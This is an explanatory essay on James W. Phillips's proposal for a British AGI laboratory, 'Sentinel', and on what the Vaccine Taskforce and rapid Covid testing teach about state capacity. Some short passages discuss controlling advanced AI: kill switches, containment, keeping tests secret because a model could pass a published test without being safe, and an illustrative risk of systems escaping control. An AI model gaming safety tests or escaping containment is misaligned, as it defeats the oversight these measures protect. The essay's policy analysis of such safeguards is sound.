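# James W. Phillips's proposal for a British AGI programme and the lessons it drew from Covid

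## Who James Phillips is and what he proposed in 2023

James W. Phillips is a British neuroscientist who advised Boris Johnson on science and technology in the prime minister's office from April 2020 to 2022. In 2023 he co-wrote the paper *Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership*. He was also a lead author of a plan for a national AI laboratory, which the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published in June of that year. He came to the subject after working on the government's response to Covid. British ministers have since set up AI taskforces, in 2023 and again in 2026, modelled on the unit that secured the country's Covid vaccines, so it matters how good a guide the pandemic is.

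Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual work, though Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, concede that the term has no precise definition. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This second term originally had a narrower meaning, as some of the people who introduced it recall in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Their July 2023 white paper used it only for models whose abilities might severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction.

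Sovereign capability is a state's ability to build or run a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, the Cambridge University initiative ai@cam uses "AI sovereignty" more broadly, to mean a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI by its own priorities. A country could plausibly govern AI well without being able to build the best systems, though much of the disagreement over Phillips's ideas is about whether this is true.

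### From neuroscience to Downing Street

Phillips had never held an office job when he entered No 10, a few months after finishing his PhD. As a student he had become interested in why some ways of organising and funding scientists work better than others, which led him to a circle of people studying Bell Labs and the early ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, belonged to the same circle. In January 2020 Cummings published a blog post inviting "weirdos and misfits" from outside politics to work in government, and Phillips was one of those he took on.

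Phillips described how he started work at Downing Street in *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview for the policy newsletter Statecraft. Before his first day, a colleague asked him to phone around and find out what the government's Covid response was missing. He spent about ten days making calls from his parents' garden, asking each contact for five more people who thought differently. He arrived at Downing Street on 15 April 2020, during the first lockdown and three days after Johnson left hospital.

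Phillips was a special adviser, a temporary government adviser whom a minister chooses personally, rather than a career civil servant. Britain has few of them. By Phillips's count, a prime minister has seven or eight working on policy, while almost everyone else in government is a permanent official who stays when ministers change. Phillips worked in the No 10 Policy Unit and also advised the secretary of state responsible for science. He believes he was the unit's first science and technology lead. He had no fixed brief, which he thought useful in a crisis because nobody can order an adviser to look into a mistake that nobody has noticed. He worked on rapid Covid testing and on the creation of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research.

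His team also talked to AI researchers and was alarmed by what it heard, as Phillips (2023) later recounted in *Mind games*, an article for the Spectator. People inside the technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was discussing in public. Some were frightened of systems they could neither predict nor control. Readers cannot check this second-hand testimony from unnamed people, but it has some weight because the researchers had little obvious reason to tell a government adviser that they could not control their own product.

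### The 2023 paper and the argument around it

The paper on liberal democratic control of AGI appeared before 13 June 2023, when a report by Blair and Hague cited it in a passage on how little computing power the British state would own by 2026. The account below draws on Phillips's other work and statements from that year, not on the text of the paper, so it does not cover the paper's own programme and costings.

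Phillips wrote in the Spectator that he feared a race among private firms. The heads of the main laboratories had signed a letter listing AI as an extinction risk, but none felt able to slow down because doing so would put them out of contention. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected some form of human-level intelligence within a decade, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected superintelligence by 2030 or 2031. Phillips wrote that if they were right, a few companies would end up controlling both the technology and its oversight. He had little faith in the companies' safety tests, which they ran on models they had already built, with partners they had chosen.

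Most of Phillips's proposals were restraints on AI development. He wanted a proper audit of the risks before any release, and an independent body to judge them. He suggested a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and physical security around advanced systems, including "kill switches". He also suggested an international collaborative laboratory through which governments would control development, so that no company did it alone. He admitted that this would be slower and more expensive than leaving the work to companies.

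Restraints of this kind do not obviously require a state to build anything, but Phillips wanted it to build AI as well as regulate it. His reason, given in the Guardian in May 2023, was that only people who have built the technology understand it deeply enough. Medicines regulators do not invent drugs, but they can rely on a settled science of trials and doses. Blair and Hague argue that nobody can yet reduce AI models to laws and theories, and that researchers keep discovering new abilities in existing models. An AI regulator would therefore have to develop its own methods as it went along. On this view, regulating AI is a form of research, and the state needs people who can do that research.

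That seems right, and it supports a public body whose staff study the inner workings of models and train some of their own. It is less clear that it supports training the world's largest models, which costs vastly more and may teach a regulator only a little extra.

Blair and Hague also argued that companies controlling advanced AI could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, perhaps more powerful than the state, and that competition gave them reasons to put safety second. They granted that many of these companies had so far behaved very responsibly, but thought it unwise to plan on that lasting. They also worried that British AI relied too heavily on one firm, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

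Cummings, Phillips's former boss, had similar ideas. In *Snippets 10*, a newsletter post of March 2023, he wrote that No 10 would gain some leverage if it urgently bought about 100,000 of the specialised chips used to train AI. The government was then planning for 3,000. He thought the larger purchase was unlikely, and warned that most politicians who called for a "Manhattan Project" for safe AGI had little idea how the original had worked.

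### Sentinel

The June 2023 report sets out the detailed version of the programme, a laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and two colleagues (2023) wrote the report for the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, and Blair and Hague signed it.

Sentinel's main task would be to find ways to look inside advanced AI systems and test them for danger, while working out rules for them. It would also develop methods of containing them. Some of its tests would stay secret, because a model trained on a published test may pass it without being safe. Sentinel would also advise Britain and its partners on how the technology was likely to develop. For example, it might judge when superintelligence was likely to arrive within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. It would also fund kinds of AI that companies were neglecting, particularly algorithms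 that are easier to interpret and control than today's language models.

This makes Sentinel an unusual frontier laboratory. Blair and Hague write that it should assess and understand the most capable systems, but not push capabilities further without improvements in safety, so it was not meant to be a British OpenAI. Yet they also hoped it would invent algorithms that, "if scaled", could match the companies' models in a safer form. They leave unclear whether Sentinel would do the scaling itself, which would greatly affect the cost.

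On organisation the plan is much firmer. Blair and Hague set out conditions that they call red lines, and they expected the laboratory to fail if the government crossed them:

- Sentinel would have the legal and financial freedoms of ARIA, so that it could hire top technical people and strike deals with companies quickly.
- A technical expert would run it, such as the head of a leading industrial laboratory, free of bureaucratic hindrance. If that took new legislation, the government should legislate.
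- It would keep a high level of information security, both to stop dangerous models leaking to hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems inside the building.
- It would have enough money to work at the cutting edge. As a yardstick the report gives DeepMind's budget before its merger with Google, about £1 billion a year, most of which probably went on salaries and computing.

They thought it better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter globally.

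At first, the laboratory would get access to other companies' models by agreement. Companies could pledge to hand over their code and other details for inspection, and might receive public data for training in return. Later, international law might require firms above a certain size to take part. Allied countries could join from the start without paying a premium. The laboratory would become an international regulator within five years. Blair and Hague compared it loosely to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

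Part of the money would come from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The report proposed winding down the institute's AI work, arguing that the institute had failed to keep the country at the cutting edge. Sir Adrian Smith, the institute's director, rejected the criticisms, Times Higher Education reported. Blair and Hague cited Mila, the Montreal institute under the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as evidence that a public laboratory can do better. One of the report's authors had helped with an analysis that ranked Mila 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers, despite its relatively small budget. The ranking is decent evidence that public money can buy good research, but we can infer little from it about whether public money can buy frontier models, since a paper can be highly cited without anyone having trained a very large system.

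### Could Britain run a frontier laboratory?

In 2023 Britain was far behind in AI. Blair and Hague put the state's yearly AI spending at £200 to £300 million, just over 1 per cent of its research and development budget. The country owned 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. The large public supercomputer due in 2026 would let the whole British state train roughly one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so. The government's plan included 3,000 chips, a tenth of what OpenAI had used for a single model, and Blair and Hague wanted 30,000. The government had just given its new AI taskforce £100 million, less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget. Blair and Hague wrote that Britain would need extra money on the scale of HS2, its high-speed railway, to be a serious player.

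The yardstick of £1 billion a year was probably too low even then. Blair and Hague themselves wrote that training runs for models such as OpenAI's cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that billion-dollar runs were close. The computing power used for the largest models was doubling roughly every six months. They did not expect that pace to hold fully, but they expected spending on training to keep rising. Microsoft put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, roughly eight times DeepMind's old annual budget.

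The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sentinel. Companies also pay to run their models for customers, which a public laboratory would mostly not do, and studying the frontier can cost less than competing there. Even so, one billion-dollar training run would have cost around three times what the British state spent on AI in a year. If "cutting edge" means keeping pace with the leading companies, Britain would need to spend many times what it did in 2023 to pass Blair and Hague's funding test.

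Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, draws a harsher conclusion. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, published days after the government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI venture fund, he called the British debate "slightly dishonest". He argued that nobody sensible would train a large language model in Britain, because energy costs too much and the government had sided with rights holders over AI developers on copyright. Both obstacles are real, but both are at least partly matters of policy. A government that wanted a national laboratory badly enough could exempt it from the copyright rules and subsidise its energy. Renting computing power abroad would also get around the energy problem, but it would bring back the dependence that the laboratory was meant to end.

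Clegg finds Britain's reliance on American technology astonishing and would have the country run open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, on machines in Britain. He noted that the leading open-source models were Chinese and said this would not much trouble him. He also sits on the board of Nscale, a British data-centre company that has promised to build a large "sovereign" site in Essex and would presumably profit from such a policy. His position there is a reason to read his advice with some care, though it does not affect the price of electricity.

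The foreign-policy institute Chatham House, which has no such stake, takes a similar view of the funding. Its July 2026 comment, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, advises that Britain cannot and should not try to out-build the United States or China, given limited funds, expensive energy and unpopular data centres. It recommends enough computing capacity on British soil to run AI models for critical purposes, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and joint projects with other middle powers. The Tony Blair Institute later came to prefer an open-source laboratory. The 2023 report had already proposed public funding for an open language model and noted that one open version of Meta's LLaMA model had cost only £1.5 million to train.

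The argument from dependence has strengthened since 2023. In 2026 the American government temporarily limited access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently at the sole discretion of the White House, according to Chatham House. Phillips and his co-authors had worried mainly about what private companies might do with their power, but in this case an allied government restricted access.

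People who accept this point still disagree about the remedy. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has published an argument that middle powers need good access to frontier models above all else, and that American laboratories have their own reasons to offer partnerships. On that view, money spent on a rival laboratory would do more good elsewhere. The Centre for British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* takes the middle position that Britain should make it in the interests of Washington and the laboratories to keep giving it access, but should also be able to cope without it. Coping would require a model that nobody abroad can switch off.

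Such a model need not be the best in the world, and recent evidence helps Phillips's case. In December 2025 the Paris company Mistral, which is far smaller than the American leaders, released Large 3 for anyone to download. The model has about 675 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its release shows that a European company can train a very large model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a superpower could try. It does not put Mistral level with the American leaders, because parameters measure a model's size and not its ability.

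The 2026 restrictions also expose a weakness in Sentinel's design, which relied on companies volunteering their models for inspection. If the White House can withhold a model from allied customers, it can probably withhold it from an allied laboratory too, whatever the company has pledged. If Britain trained competent models of its own, some way behind the best, it would at least keep people who know how to do the work, and Phillips said in May 2023 that the state lacked such people. Britain could do this for far less than a frontier company spends, but it would have to drop the condition that Phillips and his co-authors set for funding a laboratory at all, which was that it be big enough to matter globally.

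## The Vaccine Taskforce and what carries over to AI

The case for trusting the British state with a project this hard relies heavily on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured the country's Covid vaccines in 2020. In early 2024 Phillips helped to write a report for Blair and Hague that ranked the taskforce's rapid creation among the most exceptional British achievements since the Second World War. He stands by that judgement in *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, an essay attacking the official Covid inquiry. The taskforce earned most of its reputation, but it bought and scaled up other people's inventions, which is easier for a government than inventing something.

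### How the taskforce began

Before the venture capitalist Kate Bingham became the taskforce's chair in May 2020, scientists at Oxford University's Jenner Institute had designed a vaccine in 65 days by adapting their earlier work on MERS, another coronavirus disease. They had started working with British manufacturers in February on ways to produce it in bulk, and had later struck a deal with the drug company AstraZeneca. Bingham (2021) gave them full credit for this in *From Wartime to Peacetime*, a lecture at Oxford.

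Inside government, the idea came from Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, who had previously led research at the drug company GSK. By 22 January he was writing to colleagues about mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The health department (DHSC) led on vaccine development until March, but Vallance feared it had too much else to do. He also thought the job was not mainly to buy and distribute vaccines, since nobody yet had one to sell. On 24 March he messaged Cummings to propose a taskforce, adding "It can't all just sit in DHSC". Cummings agreed. The government gave the lead to the business department, which had closer links with drug companies, and the next day asked Alexandra Jones, a senior official there, to start work (Jones 2025, *Witness Statement of Alexandra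 Jones*).

At first the taskforce was a small team of civil servants, who knew little about the industry, and a board of outside experts who met them by video every two weeks. Bingham sat on the board. She and Vallance both came to think the effort needed a dedicated team with industry experience. Bingham (2025) recalls in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that when the health secretary asked her on 5 May to take charge, her conditions were that she report directly to Johnson, be based in the business department, and get quick decisions and a dedicated budget. She would serve for only six months, unpaid. Once in post, she took back the job of surveying the world's vaccine candidates, which officials had given to a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines.

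### Buying before anyone knew what worked

Experts told Bingham in April 2020 that a vaccine candidate already in clinical trials had about a 15 per cent chance of success, and one that had not reached trials had 10 per cent or less. Nobody had ever developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus. About 190 candidates existed worldwide, and she first guessed that Britain would need to back ten or twelve for one to work. After her deputy, Clive Dix, and his team had examined the candidates closely, the taskforce chose seven to cover the different types of vaccine.

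Backing several vaccine candidates raises the chance that at least one works. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 15 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If a government backs seven, the chance that all of them fail is 0.85⁷, or about 32 per cent. It therefore has about a 68 per cent chance of getting at least one working vaccine, compared with 15 per cent if it backs only one.

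The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each vaccine would succeed or fail independently. If the virus had been too hard to vaccinate against, all seven would have failed, and the extra six would not have helped. Choosing different types of vaccine guards against some shared causes of failure, but not that one. Bingham says all seven turned out to be safe and effective. On the assumptions above, the odds against that were more than 500,000 to one, so either the experts had been too pessimistic, Dix's team chose very well, or the successes had a common cause. Bingham herself thought Britain had been lucky that the virus mutated slowly. The portfolio was a sensible precaution given what people knew in May 2020, but its perfect record was probably due in part to luck.

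A company normally builds up mass production only after trials have shown that a product works. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that waiting for results would have added another year. The government therefore paid companies to expand manufacturing and run trials at the same time, knowing that it might lose the money. It limited the possible loss by paying in stages, with further sums due when a vaccine proved effective and when doses arrived. The upfront commitments came to £900 million, and the doses cost a little over £10 each on average.

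Britain was also a small customer. The taskforce was buying for about 30 million vulnerable people, far fewer than the United States or the European Union, and could not win a bidding war. Instead, it tried to be the most helpful client by offering companies help with manufacturing, a register of trial volunteers that grew to more than 500,000 people, and a regulator willing to review data as they came in. Even so, it nearly lost the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. In July 2020 the White House threatened to requisition the supply. Bingham's team agreed binding terms on legal liability within 24 hours, so the companies could reply that they were already committed to Britain. The deal was for 40 million doses, the most Britain could get.

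Britain gave its first vaccinations on 8 December 2020, before any other Western country. Health services gave about 132 million in 2021. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, published her findings on vaccines in April 2026. Her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites an estimate that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England among people aged 25 or older by March 2023.

### The features that get the credit

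Bingham and later admirers of the taskforce, such as the Centre for British Progress, attribute its success mostly to five features. Some of these features worked rather differently from how people remember them.

- **A measurable goal.** Johnson set three objectives: to secure vaccines for Britain, to help distribute them fairly abroad, and to prepare the country for future pandemics. Bingham turned these into seven goals for the end of the year, each with a page of measurable targets.
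- **A direct line to the prime minister.** Bingham did not have much contact with Johnson, but she believed that without his authority ministers and officials would have interfered.
- **Ring-fenced money.** This came late. The team submitted its overall business case in June, with a rough estimate of £5 billion up to the end of 2022, and the Treasury approved it only on 11 September. Negotiations went on meanwhile, because only binding contracts needed formal consent. A panel of four ministers, which began work in late August, probably mattered more. It decided on all spending above £150 million in one sitting, so that proposals no longer went from department to department.
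- **Expert outsiders in charge.** Bingham and Dix brought in people from industry, but civil servants handled contracts and project management, and only ministers could commit public money. Bingham described the taskforce as slightly outside government. Jones insists that it was never independent of it.
- **Licence to take risks.** Ministers accepted that they might pay for vaccines that failed.

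Hallett praises the taskforce, but she also credits decades of earlier research, Britain's clinical research system, existing scientific networks and the medicines regulator. Most of these were in place before 2020, and nobody could have created them in six months.

### Did units outside the system do best?

Phillips concludes from the pandemic that new units built for the purpose did well while established systems mostly failed. Besides the taskforce, his main example is RECOVERY, a very large trial of Covid treatments led from Oxford. It showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, prevented deaths. Hallett cites an estimate that by March 2021 the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. Phillips contrasts RECOVERY with ACCORD, another trial of Covid drugs, which started so slowly that it ran out of patients to test them on.

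ACCORD was also new in 2020, since it tested drugs for a disease that had only just appeared, and RECOVERY relied on ordinary NHS hospitals to enrol patients, so the contrast between them does not cleanly separate new from old. Phillips may be right that the usual processes made ACCORD slow. The two trials show that a well-designed effort can succeed where a slow one fails, but not that bypassing those processes usually works.

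To know that, we would also have to count the special units that disappointed, which people rarely cite as models. The government set up a Therapeutics Taskforce in May 2020 to find treatments. One closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the treatments programme as slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine one, with more limited results. Bingham said she declined to take on this work partly because she found "open warfare" between the business and health departments, and partly because RECOVERY was already running well. She kept responsibility for antibodies that might protect people whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine, but by her own account the Vaccine Taskforce failed in this area. It wanted to buy AstraZeneca's antibody treatment in advance, but the chief medical officer advised against a large order and the government bought none in advance.

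Phillips could fairly reply that the Therapeutics Taskforce sat inside the health department, so its troubles support his argument. He may well be right, in which case calling a unit a taskforce achieves little unless it also sits outside the department that would normally do the job. Some evidence from abroad also suggests that the vaccine model's success was not just luck. A Moderna executive told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up his company's vaccine, was very similar to the British taskforce. But both programmes backed some of the same vaccines against the same virus, so they are not two independent tests of the model. Phillips admits an obvious bias, having belonged to the improvised part of the response.

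### Buying vaccines and building AGI

Johnson told Bingham he hoped the first successful vaccine would have a British flag on it. She replied that her task was to find one that worked, wherever it came from. The first vaccine Britain approved came from an American company and its German partner. The taskforce succeeded partly because it did not insist on sovereign capability. The national AGI programme Phillips wants would have to do the work of the Jenner Institute and AstraZeneca as well as the taskforce's.

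The nearest equivalent to Bingham's job in AI would be bargaining for access to other people's models. The Centre for British Progress proposes something like this: Britain would offer American companies, which are struggling to find sites and power for data centres, good terms for building them here in return for guaranteed access to their best models. This is the "best client" strategy again, and I expect it to carry over better than any plan for Britain to build its own models.

 

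The weakness of a purchase contract is that the US government can overrule the seller. In July 2020 a signed contract was enough to hold off the White House. But in June 2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from British users for three weeks, and it is not clear that a contract with the company would have prevented this.

A measurable goal is harder to carry over to AI. The taskforce could count doses, and a trial could show whether a vaccine worked. AGI has no agreed definition, and no accepted test can show that an advanced AI system is safe. Ministers could still set targets for parts of the programme, such as the computing capacity under British control or the time it takes to examine a new model, but a laboratory might meet all of them without getting any closer to controlling AGI.

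The prime minister's backing would matter at least as much for AI, but it would be harder to keep. In 2020 people were dying every day, and lockdown cost far more than vaccines. Officials valued the economic benefit of ending the pandemic at between £10 billion and £200 billion. Bingham thought their method unfit for purpose, but even the lowest figure was twice the taskforce's estimated budget. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AGI, and the Centre for British Progress concedes that AI's arrival will not be as obvious as the pandemic's. Ring-fenced money and a single panel of ministers would therefore be more useful to an AI programme than they were to Bingham, because the programme could not count on a crisis to make the Treasury act quickly.

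Expert leadership carries over too, but it would cost more. Bingham worked unpaid, Dix volunteered, and AstraZeneca sold its vaccine at cost. To avoid conflicts of interest, Bingham's firm agreed not to invest in Covid vaccine companies while she was in post, and one of its funds suspended vaccine trading until a year after she left. People can accept such terms for six months in an emergency. An AI laboratory would need its staff for years, and would have to compete for them, and for chips, with the companies whose models it hoped to inspect.

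The taskforce's licence to take risks is the lesson that needs the most care when applied to AI. The taskforce gambled with money, while the medicines regulator judged safety separately and dealt with the companies directly. Companies tested their vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before the regulator approved them, and a vaccine that failed its trial wasted money and went no further. An advanced AI system might do harm while its makers were still developing it, which is why Phillips wanted kill switches and physical security. Backing several vaccines worked because one good vaccine made up for any number of failures. A safe AI system would not make up for a dangerous one, and each additional system would add to the risk. If each of seven systems had a 2 per cent chance of escaping control, again purely for illustration, the chance of at least one escape would be about 13 per cent.

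Sentinel would also have developed AI and later regulated it, two jobs that the vaccine effort kept separate. Even if Phillips is right that regulators need to have built AI themselves, the vaccine case suggests that someone outside the laboratory should have the power to stop its work.

### After the emergency

Phillips complains that the government closed the taskforce too early. In December 2020 Bingham and Dix recommended a permanent agency to coordinate vaccine development and manufacturing, but the government did not publish their paper at the time. In June 2022 it announced that the taskforce would close and permanent bodies would take over its functions. It had already cancelled a contract with Valneva, a French company that was expanding a vaccine plant in Scotland. Three weeks after the cancellation, Valneva announced successful trial results. Bingham believes officials had gone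 back to their old distrust of business.

When the inquiry's lawyer asked how she had done on Johnson's third objective, preparing for the next pandemic, Bingham answered "Very modestly." She said that the plans existed but that nobody in government was leading their implementation. This may be the most important part of the record for Phillips's proposal, because a national AI laboratory would also have to last through long periods when ministers were busy with something else. A body with its own legislation, like ARIA, is harder to close than a temporary unit inside a department, so Phillips and his co-authors had good reason to want ARIA's legal footing for Sentinel.

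## Rapid testing in 2020 and the case against Whitehall

While Bingham was buying vaccines, Phillips was trying to change how Britain tested for the virus, and by his own account he largely failed. This experience contributed a lot to his low opinion of Whitehall, the central government departments and their permanent civil servants. His argument about testing was good and the government took a long time to accept it, but it is harder to tell whether officials were slow for the reasons he gives.

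### How the policy changed

In spring 2020 Britain relied on PCR tests, which detect tiny amounts of the virus's genetic material in a laboratory. They are very sensitive, meaning they miss few infected people, but slow and expensive. Rapid tests, such as the lateral flow tests that people later used at home, are cheap and quick but miss more infections. Phillips told Statecraft that British rules at first excluded any test less sensitive than PCR.

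In phone calls before joining No 10, he had found people who thought this was a mistake, including some Cambridge PhD students. Junior scientists in this network modelled what would happen if the government used a less sensitive test on huge numbers of people, with or without symptoms, and put their work online in April. Cherif and Hasanov (2020), two economists at the International Monetary Fund, also proposed giving up some accuracy for scale and speed. They wanted governments to push up production because they expected the market alone to be too slow.

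For three months Phillips and a loose network of officials and outside scientists wrote notes and looked for someone who could change the policy. In mid-July, Cummings stopped him in a corridor to ask about the coming winter, and Phillips said he was very worried. He set out his argument in a 20-page paper and sent it on 19 July to a WhatsApp group that included Cummings. Phillips has since published the paper and some of the messages.

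Phillips proposed testing the saliva of everyone in the country every week. He wanted to use RT-LAMP, which copies viral genetic material at a constant temperature and so needs simpler equipment than PCR. He hypothesised that weekly testing would eliminate Covid without any social distancing. He asked for independent modellers to check this, and wanted the government to start buying tests and arranging the logistics in the meantime, much as Bingham was doing with vaccines. He wrote that the risk of a disastrous second wave was a national emergency even if the probability was below 25 per cent.

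Phillips now describes this as the same idea as the home tests. The reasoning is the same, but the home tests used lateral flow, which is a different technology. The one-page summary of his paper allows for it only in the words "equivalently scalable technology".

Cummings called a meeting with Vallance, the deputy chief medical officer Jonathan Van-Tam, directors of the Wellcome Trust (a medical research charity) and several others. Phillips recalls that essentially everyone agreed with him, and that Johnson's private secretary for health said the government had clearly made a mistake. They briefed Johnson, and orders went out to pursue rapid testing.

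That left about two months to prepare for winter. Phillips says other countries bought the tests before Britain did, despite its head start, though the government had hundreds of millions in stock by the second lockdown in November. Officials then insisted on a way to record who had taken a test, and for weeks told Johnson it would take a long time. Phillips's team asked the Royal Mint, which makes Britain's coins, for a forgery-proof card. Hundreds arrived within about three days, and Phillips showed one to Johnson on 13 November.

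Rapid tests gave hospitals, care homes and schools some extra protection that winter. But the government did not announce its offer of tests for everyone until 9 April 2021, according to the health department's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). That was about a year after the first modelling.

### Why a less sensitive test can find more cases

The core of the argument is one multiplication:

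cases found = infected people reached × test sensitivity

Suppose 100,000 people in a region have the virus. A PCR programme with 99 per cent sensitivity reaches 20,000 of them, mostly people with symptoms, and finds 19,800. A rapid-test programme with 50 per cent sensitivity reaches 80,000 and finds 40,000. With these sensitivities, the less sensitive test finds more cases whenever it reaches at least twice as many infected people. As Phillips wrote in his July paper, an infected person whom nobody tests is in effect a false negative.

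The multiplication probably understates the case for rapid tests. The most infectious people tend to carry the most virus, which makes them the easiest to detect, so a test that misses half of all infections may miss a much smaller share of the most infectious people. Fast results also help because someone who waits two days for a PCR result can infect others in the meantime.

It also leaves out false alarms. If the rapid test wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of healthy people, testing 80 per cent of the region would produce about 24,000 false alarms alongside the 40,000 real cases. If infections then fell to a tenth of their starting level, the programme would find 4,000 real cases and still produce about 24,000 false alarms. People would have good reason to doubt their positive results just as the policy was succeeding. Giving a PCR test to everyone who tested positive would fix most of this,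 but it would add some delay and still require laboratories.

### What mass testing could achieve

In April 2020, economists were already arguing over whether whole-population testing was practical. In *A workable strategy for Covid-19 testing*, Cleevely, Susskind and colleagues (2020) criticised the American economist Paul Romer's proposal to test people at random. They calculated that a government would have to test more than 21 per cent of the population every day to reduce the virus's reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) to the level the plan required. They preferred to test the most exposed groups regularly.

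Testing everyone on a weekly rota is more efficient than testing people at random, though it covers only about 14 per cent of people a day, which seems to fall short of that figure. If each person has a one-in-seven chance of a test each day, a newly infected person waits seven days for one on average, and some wait much longer. On a weekly rota the average wait is about four days and nobody waits more than seven. Random testing would have to cover 25 per cent of the population daily to match that average. The objection is therefore weaker against Phillips's plan than against Romer's, provided that nearly everyone turns up every week, which in Britain would have meant more than nine million tests a day.

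A positive result also prevents infections only if the person then stays at home. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report on testing that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published in November found that people told to isolate had too little financial and practical support. If that kept people from isolating, it could undo much of the advantage of scale. In the example above, if half of the 40,000 people with positive rapid tests isolated and everyone with a positive PCR test did, the two programmes would isolate almost the same number of infectious people.

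Liverpool began offering lateral flow tests in November 2020. Iain Buchan, who led the evaluation, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the scheme was voluntary and open to all. Such a programme can show how many people come forward and what the tests detect, but it cannot establish what would happen if everyone were tested every week.

Slovakia came closer to what Phillips wanted. He cites a 2021 study in *Science* as showing that mass testing there markedly reduced the share of people with the virus, but adds that the country built no lasting system and could not sustain the gain. This is decent evidence that mass testing can reduce infections for a while, but it falls far short of supporting the July claim that testing alone would eliminate the virus. Phillips accepts that parts of his paper did not hold up.

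He also reasonably asks why officials demanded stronger evidence for mass testing than for lockdown, which did far more harm. A large trial in early autumn would have cost far less than a lockdown, and if it had failed, the country would mainly have lost money.

### Phillips's diagnosis

Phillips blames the delay mainly on who held the senior jobs. He told Statecraft that the officials who could have changed the policy could not weigh the argument for themselves, so they trusted major international bodies over what they saw as a group of misfits in No 10. The weakness spread downwards, because a manager who doesn't understand modelling cannot tell which modeller to hire. He saw crisis-management jobs go to people who had spent their whole careers on tax and spending. Cummings (2025) makes a related complaint that officials treated the prime minister's power to reject their choices for certain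 posts as purely theoretical.

Hiring and procurement rules slowed the work further. Key appointments took months, and at one point Phillips offered to pay experts out of his own salary. After the July decision, the government gave rapid testing to the organisation that already ran PCR testing, which put people who had blocked the idea in charge of it. Phillips says they spent months asking why they were doing it, until Sir John Bell, a professor of medicine at Oxford, took up the cause. He concludes that a government going against the consensus needs to hire a new team for the job.

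The documents show that Phillips and his allies had a serious argument early, pressed it inside No 10, and foresaw the winter that followed. But we mostly have only Phillips's word for what people said at the meeting, why officials resisted beforehand, and who obstructed the policy afterwards. He took part in the events, admits he is biased, and chose which messages to publish.

In one of those messages, from July 2020, he accused SAGE, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, of dismissing the idea "on spurious grounds". If scientists were resisting too, the lack of scientific training he blamed cannot be the whole explanation. Some experts may have been applying a standard from clinical medicine, where a test guides the treatment of a single patient and missing an infection is a serious error. When Cummings finally put the argument to Vallance and the others, they accepted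 it in one meeting. So the state already had people who could judge it but no reliable way of putting it to them in April, a problem that would be much easier to fix than a shortage of scientists.

Another explanation is that nobody in charge of testing thought the choice of test was theirs to make. Dido Harding, who ran NHS Test and Trace, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Johnson rang her on 5 May 2020. The health secretary approached Bingham the same day. Harding said she understood her job as an operational role, expanding testing and contact tracing quickly, rather than a policy role. Her organisation was also called a taskforce at first, but someone whose job is to expand testing has little reason to ask whether it uses the right test.

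### The biosecurity meeting and ARIA

In late summer 2020 Phillips warned Cummings about engineered pathogens, and Cummings arranged a meeting with security chiefs. Cummings later said on a podcast that officials had assured him what he was asking about was impossible or ten years away. He then turned to Phillips, whom the officials did not know, and Phillips said he had done nearly all of it himself in the lab within the past two or three years.

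Phillips repeats this account and says it affects his view of the state's competence, as it would most people's. But both men who tell the story were on the same side of the argument, Cummings does not identify the techniques, and being able to carry out a technique is not the same as being able to make a weapon with it. Cummings also said it did not follow that the whole biosecurity system was a disaster.

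Phillips was able to act on what he had seen by helping to set up ARIA, a research agency. The idea was older than the pandemic. Cummings had made it a condition of joining the government in 2019, and the Conservatives promised £800 million for it in that year's manifesto. But the designers used Covid to test each rule, asking whether ARIA, faced with the same crisis, could buy rapid tests, assemble the right experts and run a demonstration quickly.

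ARIA was exempt from the usual procurement rules. Most public bodies need a business case that sets out their work years ahead, but ARIA's was essentially empty. The government would first find exceptional leaders and let them choose the programmes, and a board would take main responsibility for the money. Phillips argues that ordinary controls often reduce value for money, because researchers who must explain their plans years in advance cannot easily change them.

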